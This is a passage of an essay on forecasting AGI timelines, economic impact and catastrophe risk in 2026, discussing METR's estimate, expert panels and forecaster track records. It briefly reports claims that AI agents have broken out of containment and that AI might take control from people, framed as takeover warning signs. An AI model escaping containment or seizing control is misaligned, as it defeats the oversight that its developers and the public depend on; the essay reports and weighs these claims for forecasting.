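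Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. After METR's report, he and all his co-authors thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

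This surprise bears more directly on AGI forecasts than a mathematical proof does, because it concerns the speed of AI research itself. But it also casts doubt on the model that Lifland and colleagues used to interpret it. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Most of their simpler methods, which extended recent trends, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Because the model had assigned the result a probability of less than 4%, there is reason to look for a fault in it, as Box advised, before trusting its further forecasts. Lifland and colleagues looked for one but reached no firm conclusion.

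METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Outsiders therefore can't check the main reason for the estimate.

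Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Christiano said AI might take control from people within six to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also complained that many people were only now correcting an old mistake, because Anthropic and OpenAI had described their faster pace months before.

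His complaint is fair to anyone who had ignored those companies. But AI companies have reasons to exaggerate, and Wiblin notes that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. An outside estimate deserves more weight than a company's own, so even someone who had responded correctly to the companies' claims could reasonably update again when METR published its estimate.

All these revisions came before the Riemann proof. If the forecasters had already expected AI to become very good at tasks whose results can be checked, the proof gives them little reason to bring their dates forward again. If they had expected AI to be capable of the proof only years later, they have another error to explain.

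### From AGI to the economy

A forecaster can be badly wrong about when AI will gain an ability and still be right that the economy will change slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

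The latest version of Kapoor and colleagues' view is compatible with surprising progress in AI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations can change. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but a new drug still needs years of clinical trials. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and want to know whether testing could be made faster.

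On this view, unexpectedly fast adoption should change an economic forecast a great deal, while an unexpected proof or benchmark score should hardly change it. There is some evidence that adoption has been faster than expected. Wiblin calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700% in the six months before his review, from customers who presumably found the products useful. Few forecasters had expected such growth.

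But businesses can spend heavily on AI without reorganising their work around it. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that AI use was "wide but shallow". A short run of revenue growth is also a poor guide to the long run. Wiblin notes that if Anthropic's recent growth continued, its revenue would equal the world's current output in early 2028. Something will have to slow that growth before then, and the economic forecast depends on what it is.

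A disappointing AI release can mislead people as much as a successful one. When OpenAI's GPT-5 fell short of expectations in 2025, interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* surged. They found this strange, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they ask how reliable people's evidence could have been if one product changed their view of where AI was heading. The same question applies to anyone who abandoned their view because of one successful model.

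### From AGI to catastrophe

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides a direct estimate of how much forecasts of catastrophe depend on the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports panellists' May and June responses on two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

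| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose a forecaster agrees with these figures, considers only the two scenarios, and gives rapid progress a 25% chance. Her probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If the results of 2026 raise her probability of rapid progress to 50%, her probability of catastrophe rises to 6%. Even if she becomes certain of rapid progress, it rises only to 10%. To go higher, she would have to raise her estimate of the risk if progress is rapid, and a solved mathematics problem is weak evidence about that.

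Conditional forecasts like these depend on people knowing how they would react. Carlsmith found that he had underestimated how worried he would be when he faced much stronger AI, and the panel's experts might be making the same mistake.

How AI behaves is more direct evidence of its danger than what it can do. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago many computer scientists dismissed stories of AI takeover by saying there would be warning signs first. They named AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving Millennium problems as reasons to panic. Aaronson thinks both have now happened, and objects to people who respond to each new event by denying they ever doubted it would happen and naming a harder one.

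He is right that a sceptic who named a warning sign in advance shouldn't quietly drop it. But these sceptics never said how much the sign would change their probabilities, so nobody can work out what those probabilities should be now. They may also have chosen a poor sign. Someone in 2006 could easily have assumed that an AI able to solve a Millennium problem would be able to do almost everything else, much as Litt assumed about an AI that could write one *Annals* paper. She could reasonably stop treating the solved problem as a sign of danger, if she explains that mistake. She would have no similar excuse for ignoring the agents that broke out of containment.

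More direct evidence may come from smaller disasters. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such an event happens, both groups think it has an even chance of coming by 2035.

### Whose forecasts of risk to trust

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between how accurately people forecast AI progress and how worried they were about extinction were close to zero, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that none was statistically significant. If the more accurate forecasters had tended to be more worried, that would have been a reason to take the worry more seriously.

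That result rules out a strong link, but not a moderate one. With about 169 participants, chance could produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. The accuracy scores were also rough, since they were based on only 38 questions, several with outcomes that shared a cause. If only a third of the variation in scores reflected real skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.17. Many of the questions were about subjects like hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so the scores didn't specifically measure skill at forecasting AI.

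The next questions resolve in 2030, and some bear more directly on the disagreement about AGI. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will favour the specialists by nine to one on when AGI arrives, but it won't show who is right about extinction.

Skill at forecasting AI's abilities may also not carry over to forecasting how society will respond. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, makes this point using Kokotajlo's record. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021, Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents and 2026 to be the age of the AI assistant. He also expected a large surge in AI propaganda and the internet to split into separate ideological networks, neither of which happened as he described.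 *AI 2027* also did well on technology, but wrongly had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project says its largest error in that scenario was about how much the public would care about AI.

According to Nardo, Kokotajlo and others forecast technology well because they took steady trends seriously, even when those trends pointed to strange outcomes. Questions such as whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI have no steady trend to extend. The list of correct and incorrect predictions is informal, and bold political predictions may have been harder to get right. Still, Kokotajlo expected too much social change, while most forecasters expected too little technical progress. A forecaster who responded to both errors by moving every forecast towards faster change would make her social forecasts worse.

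This matters for AGI dates too, because governments and companies can slow AI down. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast only what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically possible, so anyone who wants to predict the actual date also has to forecast the politics. The panel's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after their survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count towards the forecast, because Anthropic had already released both models.
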